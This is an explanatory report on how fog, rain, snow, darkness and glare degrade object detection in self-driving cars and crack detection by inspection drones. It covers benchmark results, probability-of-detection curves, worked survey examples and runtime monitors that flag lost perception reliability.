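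In 2021 Sakaridis and colleagues tested HRNet, a model that assigns every pixel to a category such as road or person. Trained on clear images from Cityscapes, it scored 35% on ACDC. Trained on ACDC's own bad-weather images, it scored 75%, close to the 80% that a Cityscapes-trained version scored on clear Cityscapes images. Most of the loss therefore came from the model's unfamiliarity with the ACDC images, which differed in their Swiss roads and camera as well as in weather. Night was still the hardest condition after training on ACDC, at 65%, compared with 75% to 78% in the others. A commercial system trained in all weathers would probably lose less than Mahin and colleagues report, but night is still likely to be its worst condition.

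### Confidence scores by weather

Mahin and colleagues also measured confidence calibration. Expected calibration error groups detections by confidence score and finds the gap between each group's average score and the share of its detections that were correct. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

The YOLO detectors' error was between 1.2 and 2.1 percentage points in all conditions, and slightly lower at night than in clear weather. Faster R-CNN's error was 20 points in clear weather and rose to between 24 and 28 in the other conditions. DETR's rose from 44 points to between 53 and 58.

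YOLO's accuracy fell by half at night, but its confidence scores still matched the share of detections that were correct. The scores could therefore be useful as a live signal of trouble, but that use is limited because an object the detector misses entirely has no score. Calibration can be perfect while a car overlooks most of the people on a dark road.

The other reason is that the result depends on which boxes are counted. Detectors often produce many boxes with scores near zero, and these are well calibrated because almost all of them are wrong. Mahin and colleagues do not give a minimum score for counting a box. If 90% of the boxes had scores near zero and no calibration error, an overall error of 1.4 points would be consistent with a 14-point error among the rest, which are the ones a car acts on. Researchers should report calibration error for detections above the threshold the car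 uses, separately for each condition and type of object.

### Why another study ranks fog among the worst conditions

Vassilev and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign and found that fog and low sun degraded perception the most. The fog result is mostly compatible with a drop of 0–3% in fog, although the two seem to conflict at first.

The label "low sun" includes darkness, because the lowest setting in the first round of tests put the sun 10° below the horizon, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as night-time. The two studies therefore agree on darkness. However, Vassilev and colleagues also use this setting in a run they present as severe sun glare, so their results do not cleanly separate glare from darkness.

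The studies measured the effects of fog differently. Vassilev and colleagues tested whether confidence passed a threshold in time to stop, and judged sensitivity by how much the models disagreed. If fog lowers every confidence score, a model can fail that test while its mAP50 stays the same. Distance also matters, because a stop sign has to be detected more than 25 metres away, whereas mAP50 fully counts the many nearby cars that fog barely affects.

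Two simulated runs used a sign whose colour, texture and contrast the researchers had altered. The average score at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in clear air under a high sun, and about 0.02 in dense fog with the sun 10° above the horizon.

On ACDC's images, all five models trained in clear weather that Sakaridis and colleagues compared in 2021 did worse in fog than in rain at labelling every pixel. Mahin and colleagues found the opposite order for detecting objects. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate model for each condition, results for people, riders and bicycles were worst in fog. They attributed this to the loss of contrast combined with the small size of distant objects in the image. A car maker should therefore report results by distance as well as by weather, since an average over all distances can hide the late detections that fog causes.

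### Simulated weather and test tracks

In simulation, Vassilev and colleagues could change the fog while keeping the road, sign and camera the same, which avoids the problem of comparing different roads. They could also run hundreds of combinations that would take years to encounter outdoors. However, they acknowledge that their simulator simplifies weather and leaves out the blur of a moving camera. Its fog settings are also hard to relate to real conditions, since a setting of 67% doesn't correspond to any stated visibility in metres. Their trials with a real car tested a sign partly hidden by a person, so the trials support the finding that detection can be unstable but not the ranking of weather conditions.

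A track test measures the whole system, from camera to brakes. *Rained Out*, by the American Automobile Association (AAA), describes one such test, which CollisionWeek's *AAA Finds Automatic Emergency Braking and Lane Keeping Assistance Performance Impeded* reported in October 2021. Engineers drove production cars with automatic emergency braking towards a stopped vehicle while a nozzle sprayed water over the windscreen to imitate moderate to heavy rain. The cars hit the vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. In ideal conditions none of them hit it, according to Jalopnik's *No, Your Driver Aids Won't Work In Storms*. With lane keeping switched on, the cars left their lane 69% of the time in the simulated rain. None of the systems warned the driver or switched itself off.

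A windscreen dirtied with insects, dirt and water made little difference, so the trouble came from flowing water specifically.

A car at 35 mph needs almost twice the braking distance of one at 25 mph, so the same delay in detection is more likely to end in a collision.

The spray never reached the road or the tyres, so the test isolated the effect of wet glass on the camera's view. It left out rain in the air between the car and its target, as well as the longer stopping distance on a wet road, which would have made the results worse.

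The result measures something different from the 6–15% drop for cars in rain that Mahin and colleagues found, although it looks much worse. Emergency braking has to detect one particular car in time, and a half-second delay that hardly affects an average over thousands of images can cause a crash. The cars are also from 2021, and makers have since changed both sensors and software, so today's collision rate could be far lower. The test is still a good model for measuring that rate, because drivers can understand a conditional reliability figure such as "hit the stopped car in one run out of three".

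### Crash records

The benchmarks could be checked against crash rates in each kind of weather, since crashes are the outcome people care about. Calculating those rates requires both the number of crashes and the miles driven in each kind of weather. Suppose a fleet has 90 crashes in 90 million dry miles and 15 in 10 million wet ones. Only one in seven crashes happened in the rain, but the crash rate per mile was 50% higher than in dry weather. Outsiders cannot calculate these rates for Waymo's or Tesla's fleet from the published totals.

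The nine crashes in the US regulator's Tesla investigation show that such failures happen on real roads, but not how often they happen per mile.

Even a proper crash rate would be hard to compare with a benchmark. Fleets stop service in the worst storms and drivers switch assistance off, so the miles recorded in "rain" may be mostly drizzle. Human drivers also crash more on wet roads, so the useful comparison is between the increase for automated cars and the increase for people on the same roads. A 24% drop in mAP50 also doesn't imply 24% more crashes, because a car has many chances to detect each pedestrian as it approaches and can slow down to get more. Crash data can't yet show whether crash risk follows the same order of conditions as the benchmarks. Companies could change that by publishing miles and crashes by visibility, rainfall and light.

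### Reasoning from a degraded view

Besides detecting objects, a self-driving car's software has to work out what a poor view implies, such as whether a patch of fog that looks empty might contain a pedestrian. ObsDriveBench, the test by Yan and colleagues in which AI models struggled to weigh one sensor against another, also covers this reasoning. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions based on about 1,300 moments from real drives.

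The two best-known models in the test were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded. When the view was poor, GPT-5 correctly chose a cautious action 92% of the time, and Gemini almost always did. They were much worse at identifying where the danger was (53% and 68%) and at judging whether a proposed path was safe (54% and 72%). A model that always chose caution would presumably do well on the first kind of question, but in a car it could brake for every patch of mist, so a high score on those questions does not prove good judgement.

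GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst at choosing the sensor with the most reliable view of an object, scoring 19% and 28% respectively. Gemini may have had an advantage, because Yan and colleagues used it to refine the questions and labels before people checked them.

The results by weather are less clear than the paper's summary of "consistent performance degradation" suggests. When asked how well a given sensor could observe an object, GPT-5 was right 40% of the time in normal weather, 38% in fog, 48% in snow and 54% in sleet. Gemini scored 56% in normal weather, 57% in fog and 50% in sleet. The breakdown also appears to contain an error, because two models have identical scores in all five kinds of weather but overall scores of 46% and 12% on the same questions.

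The clearest weather effect appears in a model that Yan and colleagues trained themselves. After training only on normal weather, by day and night, it got 65% of these questions right in normal weather and 37% in snow, a relative drop of 43%. After further training on fog, rain, sleet and snow, it got 68% right in normal weather and 63% in snow, a relative drop of 7%. As with HRNet five years earlier, much of the original drop came from a lack of training on snow.

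## Measuring what weather does to automated inspection

Inspection drones photograph bridges, power lines, wind turbines and façades so that people don't have to climb them. *Reducing risks and time of inspection of critical infrastructures* (Vivalda, Vivalda and Vivalda, 2026) describes the usual steps. The team gets permission, plans the route, flies the drone along it to collect images, and runs software that looks for damage in them. An inspector then decides what to examine more closely or repair.

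Weather can spoil a drone inspection in two ways. The drone may be unable to fly or hold its position, or it may fly well but return images in which the software cannot find the damage. The reliability of the flight and the reliability of the damage detection can therefore differ widely in the same weather. For example, strong wind can ground a drone under a clear sky, and a drone may be able to fly in windless fog that hides what it is meant to photograph.

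### Hours when a drone can fly

*Weather constraints on global drone flyability* (Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues, 2021) compared drone makers' weather limits with ten years of hourly weather from around the world. The common commercial drone in the study could fly only between 0 and 40 °C, in wind up to 10 m/s, and without rain. At the median location, the weather was within these limits for 5.7 hours a day, or 2.0 hours counting only daylight. For a weather-resistant drone, with limits of −20 to 46 °C, 14 m/s and 50 mm of rain an hour, the figures were 20.4 and 12.3 hours.

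Those medians include oceans and polar regions. In the 100 most populous cities, the weather allowed the common drone to fly for a median of 5.7 daylight hours a day. Over land, rain ruled out flight 30% of the time and wind only 7%.

The time available for inspection is probably shorter than Gao and colleagues estimated, because they modelled only temperature, wind and precipitation, leaving out fog and icing. Fog can ground a drone for legal reasons too, because the EU's least restrictive category of drone flight requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. Cold shortens flights by weakening lithium batteries, even at temperatures within the makers' limits.

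Wind near a structure can also be rougher than forecast. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), a report for the US aviation regulator, found that extreme wind shear and turbulence significantly degrade low-altitude flight in cities. In *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023), Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues reviewed incident reports and found cases of drones being blown off course or failing to hold position.

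Weather resistance makes a drone more reliable only in flight. The drone may fly safely through heavy rain, but water still collects on the camera, so a team that buys one to gain flying hours could end up with more poor images.

### What reaches the camera

A drone that drifts while its shutter is open smears the image:

smear in pixels = drift speed × exposure time / width of surface that one pixel covers

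Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection*, photographed a bridge from about 5 m, with each pixel covering 0.1 to 0.2 mm and exposures shorter than 1/1000 second. At noon, with an exposure of 1/1000 second, a breeze that makes the drone drift at 0.2 m/s would smear the image by only one 0.2 mm pixel. At dusk the camera might need 1/250 second, and the same drift would smear the image by four pixels, enough to blur away a hairline crack.

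The direction of the light also matters, because light from the side deepens the shadow inside a crack, while light from straight ahead can make the crack almost disappear. Human inspectors deal with this by moving a flashlight, as *Directional Lighting-Based Deep Learning Models for Crack and Spalling Classification* (2025) points out, but researchers have done little to study how lighting affects automated inspection of concrete. Shadows also cause false alarms because their edges can look like cracks.

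Wet concrete produces glare, and water stains can resemble cracks. *Pruned U-net with multi-scale feature fusion and attention* (2025), on drone inspection of levees, lists reflections from wet surfaces among its method's limitations. Rain can also help inspection, because cracks often stay damp longest as concrete dries and stand out as dark lines.

Wind turbines pose a different lighting problem, because a camera that sets its exposure for a bright sky will record the blade too dark. In *Automated UAV-based Wind Turbine Blade Inspection*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjusted the exposure for the blade during flight, since later processing cannot restore lost detail. They tested their system in more than 120 flights at five wind farms. Those flights tested how the drone captured images and did not measure the share of blade damage that software finds in different light.

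Clouds can affect the flight itself if the drone uses its camera to locate the turbine. According to *Wind Turbine Feature Detection Using Deep Learning and Synthetic Data* (2025), some earlier methods work best when the turbine stands out against a blue sky.

### Probability of detection

Engineers measure the reliability of an inspection as its probability of detection (PoD), the probability that it will find a defect of a given size under stated conditions. PoD is more useful to a bridge owner than mAP50, which doesn't indicate how large a crack the inspection could miss.

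Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, ran a detector on 239 images of cracks whose lengths they knew and recorded each crack as a hit or a miss. They then fitted the curve that made those hits and misses most likely:

PoD(a, r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = −3.446 + 0.881·ln a + 1.058·ln r

Here a is the crack's length in millimetres and r is the image's resolution in pixels per millimetre. The table shows values from this formula next to two estimates for human inspectors that Kompanets and colleagues used for comparison. One estimate comes from the recommended practice of DNV GL, a certification company, and the other from a 2019 trial by Campbell and colleagues.

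| Crack length | Software, 0.5 pixels/mm | Software, 1.5 pixels/mm | Software, 3 pixels/mm | Inspector (DNV GL) | Inspector (Campbell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 21% | 45% | 63% | 41% | 50% |
| 50 mm | 32% | 61% | 76% | 57% | 62% |
| 100 mm | 47% | 74% | 85% | 72% | 81% |

Wind can make a drone less likely to detect cracks by forcing it to fly farther from the structure, which lowers the image resolution. One camera that Kompanets and colleagues consider reaches 3 pixels per millimetre from about 2.7 m. If gusts force the pilot to keep the drone 5.3 m away, the resolution halves and the probability of detecting a 50 mm crack falls from 76% to 61%, even if every image is sharp and the air is clear.

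The test may somewhat overstate how well the software performs. The researchers knew the crack lengths because inspectors had marked them on the steel, so the test included only cracks that a person had already found. The software may also have learned to treat the marks as a sign of a crack.

The formula has no term for weather. Researchers could add one for light or visibility, as they did for resolution, or fit a separate curve for each condition. Kompanets and colleagues cite guidance that a curve needs at least 60 samples, so separate curves for fog, dusk and wet surfaces would require at least 180 images of cracks of known size.

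### Power lines in fog, rain and snow

Power-line studies mostly report mAP50. *Robust Transmission Line Defect Detection in Fog via Structure-Preserving and Degradation-Aware Enhancement* (2026) used a public set of 6,295 aerial images. The researchers trained a detector, FogTLD-YOLO, on clear images and tested it on about 630 others, to which they added computer-generated fog. Its mAP50 fell from 90.9% in clear air to 88.7%, 82.1% and 76.1% as the fog got denser.

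General-purpose detectors did worse than FogTLD-YOLO, which was designed for fog. On a mixture of the three fog densities, one of them, YOLOv5s, found only 53% of the labelled objects, though 80% of its detections were correct. An inspector who checked only those detections would find most of them correct and could easily conclude that the fog had little effect.

The average also covers undamaged parts, which are often easier to find than damaged ones. In the same fog, another general detector, YOLOv7, had an average precision of 95.5% for undamaged insulators, which hold a live wire away from its tower, but about 50% for defective spacers, which keep parallel wires apart. FogTLD-YOLO scored 72.6% on the defective spacers. Damaged spacers may be hard to recognise in clear air too, so fog may not be the only cause. An owner should still ask for the scores on defects alone.

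Training on fog raised FogTLD-YOLO's score in the densest fog to 90.3% but lowered its score in clear air to 79.3%, probably because the researchers had converted all the training images to fog, making clear images unfamiliar. Kariri and Elleithy (2026), in *Improving Object Detection in Generalized Foggy Conditions of Insulator Defect Detection*, trained on clear and foggy images together and added a step that enhances each image. On one set of ordinary photographs, mAP50 rose from 92.9% to 99.8%. Fog training therefore doesn't have to make a detector worse in ordinary conditions, but the researchers added no fog to those test images, so the 99.8% doesn't measure performance in fog.

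*YOLOv8-eRFD-AP* (Benelmostafa, Aitelhaj and Medromi, 2025) reports that a detector trained only on clear-weather images had an mAP50 on insulators of 92.0% in clear weather, 85.2% in rain and 73.1% in snow. The relative drops were 7% in rain and 21% in snow.

Much of the fog in this research is artificial. The review *Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection* (2025) describes a widely used set of 13,000 synthetic images of insulators in fog and warns that they may not capture the complexity of real fog. Real fog is patchy, and it often comes with dim light and a wet lens. The fog settings in the FogTLD-YOLO test, like those in Vassilev and colleagues' simulator, don't correspond to stated visibilities, so a team cannot use them to set a flight limit.

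*Fog-Adaptive-YOLO* (2026) is an exception, with an mAP50 of 80.2% on a real-world fog dataset and 65.4% and 60.3% on two other fog datasets. The datasets contain different images, so the higher score doesn't show that real fog is easier. Very small defects in heavy fog remained difficult to detect.

### Cracks in poor light

Zhang, Nürnberg and colleagues (2026), in *TinyML pipeline for efficient crack classification in UAV-based structural health inspections*, tested a crack classifier small enough to run on a drone. On SDNET2018, a large public collection of concrete photographs, it reached an F1 score of 93.8%, which combines the share of reported cracks that were real with the share of real cracks that were reported. But the photographs were taken from about half a metre away, in light of 1,500 to 3,000 lux. Daylight drops below 100 lux soon after sunset, so the score doesn't measure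 how well the classifier would work in a survey at dusk.

Simulation is one way to test inspection under other lighting. *CERBERUS* (2025), a simulated benchmark, has a simple scenario in which a drone flies along a wall and a harder one in an underpass with varied lighting. The underpass also has defects in a wider range of places, so lighting alone would not explain a lower score there.

Tests in real darkness use few images. *Prototype Learning-Based Few-Shot Segmentation for Low-Light Crack on Concrete Structures* (2026) used 41 real low-light images, which other researchers had taken with an iPad on a university campus, and 1,500 images darkened with software. If a model found the cracks in 33 of the 41 real images (80%), the 95% confidence interval would run from 66% to 90%, which is too wide for a team to judge whether it can safely keep flying at dusk.

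### Why a missed crack goes unnoticed

Researchers know where the cracks are in their test images, but an inspection team doesn't. When a drone misses a crack, nothing alerts the team the way drifting out of a lane alerts a driver. Someone may find the crack at the next inspection, perhaps years later, but by then it is hard to tell whether the drone missed it or it formed afterward.

By contrast, the inspector corrects false alarms because he or she looks at them. The operator therefore sees many false alarms but almost none of the missed cracks. If fog makes the software miss more cracks and raise fewer alarms, the software can seem to have improved.

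A team can create some of the missing feedback itself. It could attach a card printed with lines of known width to the structure and check whether the software detects the lines in that day's light. It could also inspect by hand a random sample of the places the software reported as sound. If it checks 60 and finds no cracks, the software probably missed cracks in fewer than 3/60, or 5%, of the places it reported as sound. This estimate applies only to the conditions in which the drone photographed those places.

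### A survey that runs into dusk

Suppose a steel bridge has 100 cracks, each 50 mm long and in a different image. The drone takes 700 images in good daylight at 3 pixels per millimetre and 300 at dusk, when the exposure has to be 1/250 second. If it drifts at 0.25 m/s, each dusk image smears by 1 mm, which lowers the effective resolution to about 1 pixel per millimetre. Treating blur as lower resolution is a rough assumption, because Kompanets and colleagues measured the effect of resolution, not of blur. Their formula gives a PoD of 76% in daylight and 50% at dusk.

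| Light | Images | Cracks present | Cracks reported | Cracks unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 700 | 70 | 53 | 17 |
| Dusk | 300 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 68 | 32 |

The team sees only the 68 reported cracks. Nearly half of the 32 unreported ones are in the dusk images, which make up 30% of the survey.

The 285 dusk images in which the software reported no crack are the ones to retake. The software missed 15 cracks in them, or one for every 19 images, compared with about one for every 38 daylight images with no reported crack. Retaking the 15 dusk images with a reported crack is less urgent, since an inspector will examine those places anyway.

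A second flight over the 285 places, in daylight, would find about 11 of the 15 missed cracks if its misses were independent of the first flight's. They probably aren't, because a faint crack is hard to find in any light. In the worst case, the second flight would find only about 8. Unreported cracks would fall from 32 to between 21 and 24.

Retaking the 647 daylight images with no reported crack would take more than twice as many photographs. It might find 13 of the 17 missed cracks, or almost none if they are too faint to show at that resolution. Finding cracks that faint would require a closer flight.

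### What a team can do, and what it costs

The simplest measure is to set weather limits for flight, though this delays surveys. If the limits rule out 40% of days, a survey that needs six flying days will take about ten. The limits should cover light and surface wetness as well as wind and rain, because the drone maker's limits are meant for safe flight and don't ensure useful images.

Checking image quality on site costs much less. Before leaving, the team can check the resolution against an object of known size and look for blur, glare and dark areas. Resolution is worth checking even after the software has found a crack, because the estimate of the crack's width depends on it. In *Inspect Any Crack* (2026), widths estimated from images that met the recommended resolution differed from caliper measurements by an average of 7.33% across 41 places.

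The drone can do some of this work in flight. Running Zhang and colleagues' classifier shortened a small drone's flight by 4%, while a more powerful onboard computer shortened it by 24%. Choosing the image-quality threshold is harder. *Research on Synthetic Data Methods and Detection Models for Micro-Cracks* (2026) notes that detectors' performance varies considerably with this threshold, and that no unified method yet combines image quality with the detector's own uncertainty. A sharp, well-exposed image can also pass every check even though a puddle or shadow hides the crack.

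Repeat flights use battery time, and bringing the crew back another day costs far more. Flying closer also adds work, because at half the distance each image covers a quarter of the area, so the drone needs four times as many. *An Exploratory Study on Imaging Resolution, Operational Parameters, and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the workload depends on how densely the drone takes images and how much processing they need, as well as on resolution.

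Overlapping images from one flight can't replace a repeat flight, because the light is nearly the same in all of them. With the 70% and 50% overlaps that Li and colleagues used, each spot appears in six or seven images on average. A team that wants to measure a crack's growth between visits should also try to fly in similar light each time. *Robust Perspective Correction for Real-World Crack Evolution Tracking* (2025) presents a method for lining up images from different dates, but tests it only in stable daylight.

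Human review can help a great deal. Kompanets and colleagues cite a case study by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which an inspector found 60% of cracks alone and 90% with software. The extra work this review takes depends mostly on the number of false alarms. Li and colleagues tested several versions of their classifier on about 2,040 small images of bridge decks, 304 of which showed cracks. Their percentages imply that the basic version caught 195 of the cracked images and raised 39 false alarms. After training with simulated blur, fog and shadow, it caught 227 and raised 85 false alarms.

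To spare inspectors work, Li and colleagues chose a version that found 207 cracks with 41 false alarms. Kompanets and colleagues instead set their detector's threshold so low that it raised false alarms in 20% of images, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but a missed crack may endanger the bridge.

For a bridge, the version that finds more cracks seems worth the extra review time. Each image in that test covers about 60 × 60 mm, so a deck of 1,000 m² would need about 280,000 of them. At the same error rates, that version would raise about 14,000 false alarms and the other about 6,500. Reviewing them at three seconds each would take roughly 11 hours instead of 5.5, but inspectors would find 75% of cracks instead of 68%.

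Reviewers should also check images taken in poor conditions even if the software reported nothing, because a missed crack has no confidence score to mark it as doubtful. If blur or darkness has hidden the crack completely, a person won't find it either, and the drone has to photograph that spot again.

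## Detecting the loss of reliability while the system runs

An inspection team can retake a poor photograph the next day, but a car that drives into fog has to slow down within seconds. A runtime monitor is meant to signal when this is necessary. It has to infer the perception system's errors from something it can measure, because nobody labels the objects on the road as the car passes them, and without labels it cannot count the errors directly.

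### What a monitor can read

A weather service is the easiest source to add. Its reports don't depend on the vehicle's sensors and can arrive before the vehicle reaches fog. But a station 20 km away may not register mist in a river valley, and no forecast covers mud on a lens or low sun at the end of a tunnel.

A car can also estimate visibility from its own images. Lane markings have roughly the same contrast along a road, so the contrast law gives the extinction coefficient β from markings at two known distances:

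β = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If the markings have a contrast of 0.40 at 20 m and 0.20 at 50 m, β is about 0.023 per metre and visibility is about 130 m. The method fails when snow covers the paint, and it gives no warning of darkness. It also misses a greasy film on the lens, because the film lowers both contrasts by about the same factor and leaves their ratio almost unchanged.

Image-quality software looks for blur, noise and similar defects. But a hazy image may still be good enough for detection, while a small patch of glare can hide a pedestrian and barely change the overall quality score, as Aher (2026) points out in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*.

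Software can detect a blocked lens by looking for a patch of the image that stays the same while the scene moves. Telling whether the blockage matters is harder, because that depends on what it hides. Aher's monitor produces a camera health score, which tracked a detector's accuracy (mAP) closely as simulated fog thickened (a correlation of 0.95) but poorly as a simulated blockage grew (0.25).

Disagreement between sensors or detectors is another possible signal of lost reliability. If radar reports an object and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, though the monitor may not be able to determine which. Running several detectors on one camera is cheaper than adding sensors, but the detectors can all make the same mistake. In one simulated run by Vassilev and colleagues, with an altered stop sign in clear daylight, the average score of five detectors fell from about 0.65 to 0.15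 as the car approached. The spread between their scores narrowed at the same time because all five now indicated that there was probably no sign, so a monitor that measured only disagreement would have recorded an improvement.

A monitor can also measure how much an image differs from the detector's training images. This works for conditions that nobody planned for, but it is an imperfect measure of reliability. A detector may work well on an unusual bridge, and it may miss pedestrians in fog even if its training included plenty of fog.

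### Why confidence can stay high when accuracy falls

The detector already produces confidence scores, so reading them takes no extra computation. During training, a detector learns to give suitable scores to images like those in its training set, but training does not determine how it will score images unlike any of them. A detector trained in clear air can therefore be confidently wrong in fog.

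A detector gives no score to an object it misses, so its average score can rise as detection gets worse, even when the scores are well calibrated, like those of the YOLO detectors at night. Suppose a detector finds five nearby cars with scores of 0.95 and five distant ones with scores of 0.65, for an average of 0.80. Fog then hides the distant cars and lowers the other scores to 0.90. The average rises to 0.90, although the detector now misses half the cars.

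*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor that treats a lidar detector's low confidence as a sign of error. It rated the monitor by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen frame with an error than to one without. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. This monitor scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, probably because crowded frames contain more objects to miss but also more objects that are easy to detect with high confidence.

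Aher compared several signals that a monitor can use to warn that an object detector is about to fail. The tests used road images with artificial fog, rain, blur and other defects, with severity increasing from 0 to 1. Aher counted the detector as having failed when its mean average precision (mAP) had dropped by 20%, and defined the monitor's lead as the difference in severity between its warning and that failure.

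| Signal | Correlation with the detector's mAP | Lead before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three image-quality measures | 0.59–0.73 | none |
| Average confidence score | 0.90 | none |
| Distance from clear images | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Aher's health score | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Confidence followed accuracy here, but it fell too late to give a warning. A more sensitive alarm threshold might have produced an earlier warning, though also more false alarms.

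### Adaptive autonomy for rescue drones

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) combines several of these signals in a design for DroneResponse, a system of small drones for emergencies such as river rescues. Normally, a drone that finds a possible victim starts tracking the person and then notifies the operator. If the drone's vision has become unreliable, the design requires it to ask the operator before it starts tracking.

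The drone estimates reliability in two ways. Software tags each training image with conditions such as rain, snow or low light, and tags the live video in the same way during flight. The drone compares the two sets of tags to calculate a coverage score, which drops when it starts snowing if few training images show snow. A statistical model also estimates what share of real people the detector would find in the present conditions, at a fixed rate of false alarms.

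The other estimate measures the detector's uncertainty. The drone runs the detector several times with different parts of the network switched off at random, and allows for noise from the camera. If the outputs vary widely, uncertainty is high.

The drone records a loss of reliability if uncertainty is above one threshold or coverage is below another. Three rules then determine what it does:

- If the confidence score reaches the detection threshold and reliability is normal, the drone starts tracking and notifies the operator.
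- If the score reaches the detection threshold but the drone has recorded a loss of reliability, it sends a high-priority alert and asks for permission to track.
- If the score is between a lower alert threshold and the detection threshold, the drone sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its current task.

Suppose a drone detects a possible victim in snow with a score of 0.43, above the detection threshold of 0.40. In familiar weather it would start tracking, but because its training included little snow, it sends the sighting to the operator, who can confirm it, reject it or request more images. If the operator requests more images, the drone moves to get a better view.

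Snow can also lower the scores of real victims, and the rules don't cover victims who score below the alert threshold. If the threshold is 0.20 and a person in the water scores 0.15, no rule applies, even if the drone has recorded a loss of reliability. The design therefore guards against false sightings better than against missed victims. One remedy would be to mark a stretch of river as not yet searched if the drone recorded a loss of reliability while searching it.

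The operator's time is also limited. When too many drones send requests for help at once, Abraham and colleagues propose handling the most urgent first and letting the other drones choose their actions autonomously in the meantime. But because weather affects every drone in the area, ten drones searching in the same snowstorm may all need help together, and some will then act alone in conditions where the design requires a human.

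The design suits tasks in which a drone can wait for an answer, so it would not work for emergency braking. Abraham and colleagues built some parts of the proposed system, including the weather classifier, but did not test the thresholds or the complete system.

### Risk models that update in flight

Other drone software monitors the risk to the flight itself. Petit and Lussier Desbiens (2026), in *MOAR Planner*, describe a route planner for a drone that lands on power lines to inspect them. During flight, the drone estimates four risks between 0 and 1: wind (W), loss of communication (C), loss of position (L) and low battery (B). The wind estimate, for example, uses the wind speed and how close the motors are to their limits. The planner then adjusts how much weight it gives to safety, time and energy:

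- safety: 1 + (W/2 + C/4 + L/4 − B)
- time: 1 − (W/2 + C/4 + L/4 − B)
- energy: 1 + (W/2 + B/2)

It multiplies each factor by a starting weight and scales the results so that they add up to 1. With equal starting weights and a wind risk of 0.8, safety gets 41% of the total and time 18%, so the drone takes a wider path around the cables. If the battery risk also rises to 0.8, safety drops to 16% and time rises to 37%. The drone then takes a shorter path closer to the cables, even though the wind is just as strong. Flying closer may be less dangerous than running out of battery, which would bring the drone down, but the risk is a good reason to end a windy flight early.

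Petit and Lussier Desbiens tested the planner in simulation and in real flights. The planner calculated a route in about 0.01 seconds, fast enough to respond to gusts. But the four risks it considers don't include the risk that a camera can no longer detect a defect.

*A Bayesian Approach to Risk-Based Autonomy, with Applications to Contact-Based Drone Inspections* (Rothmund, Thieme and colleagues, 2023) simulates a drone that presses an ultrasound probe against metal surfaces to measure their thickness. When a measurement fails, the cause could be a dirty surface or a broken probe, and the drone updates the probability of each after every attempt.

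It chooses its next step by comparing costs in minutes. Another attempt costs 0.5 minutes, skipping the point costs 10 and an uncontrolled collision costs 20. If P is the probability of getting a measurement and H the probability of a collision, another attempt is worthwhile when

0.5 + 20H + 10(1 − P) < 10

The drone should try again if its chance of success is above 5% when there is almost no risk of a collision, or above 15% when that risk is 5%.

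In one simulation, the probe was broken from the start. The drone tried the first point three times and then moved on, because a bad surface was the more likely explanation. After three more failures at the second point and one at the third, a fault in the drone was likely enough to justify maintenance. The next measurement after maintenance succeeded, so the drone revised its estimates for the first two points and went back to measure them.

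The same reasoning could help to tell a dirty lens from a difficult wall, because a dirty lens causes trouble everywhere the drone goes. But it works only if the drone can detect that an attempt has failed. The failure is obvious when an ultrasound probe gets no reading, but a camera that misses a crack still returns an ordinary photograph.

Several related models also focus on the aircraft. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) proposes evaluating a drone's reliability in real time, and its documentation describes estimating the probability of failure from the state of the motors, battery and processor. *Risk Assessment of Obstacle Collision for UAVs Under Off-nominal* calculates the risk that gusts will push a drone into an obstacle, using data from real flights at NASA with simulated obstacles and wind. An inspection drone also needs a perception monitor.

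Detecting a loss of reliability must also change what the vehicle does. *ReSonAte* (2021) updates a risk estimate during operation and can trigger a simple response, such as stopping a car, when the risk passes a threshold. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that work on sensors and work on tyre grip each improve one component but do not set the safety limits a vehicle should stay within.

The contrast law can supply such a limit for visibility. If visibility is 130 m, as estimated from the lane markings, software that needs 5% contrast would first detect a grey coat with an initial contrast of 20% at about 60 m. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car would have to slow to about 19 m/s (70 km/h) to stop within that distance.

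### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Aher's monitor estimates the severity, s, of twelve camera problems from a single image and multiplies them into one health score:

H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

The exponents reflect how dangerous Aher judged each problem to be, with 1.30 for fog and 1.84 for a blocked lens. At a severity of 0.3, fog alone gives a score of 0.63 (degraded), while a blocked lens alone gives 0.52 (critical). Multiplying the readings keeps eleven healthy ones from hiding a serious fault in the twelfth, as they would in an average.

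The monitor's estimates differed from the correct health score by an average of 0.064. But the "correct" score comes from the same formula, so this average measures how well the monitor estimates the formula's result, not how well it predicts missed pedestrians. The comparison with the detector's mAP is better evidence, but it also reveals false alarms. The monitor's alarm went off for all twelve problems as they worsened, including the five that never made the detector fail. Its long lead is partly due to how easily it is triggered. In fog, the formula crosses the alarm threshold of 0.8 at a severity of only about 0.16.

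Aher trained the monitor only on artificial defects, yet it recognised real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84%. This is encouraging, although recognising snow is easier than estimating how much less reliable snow makes the detector.

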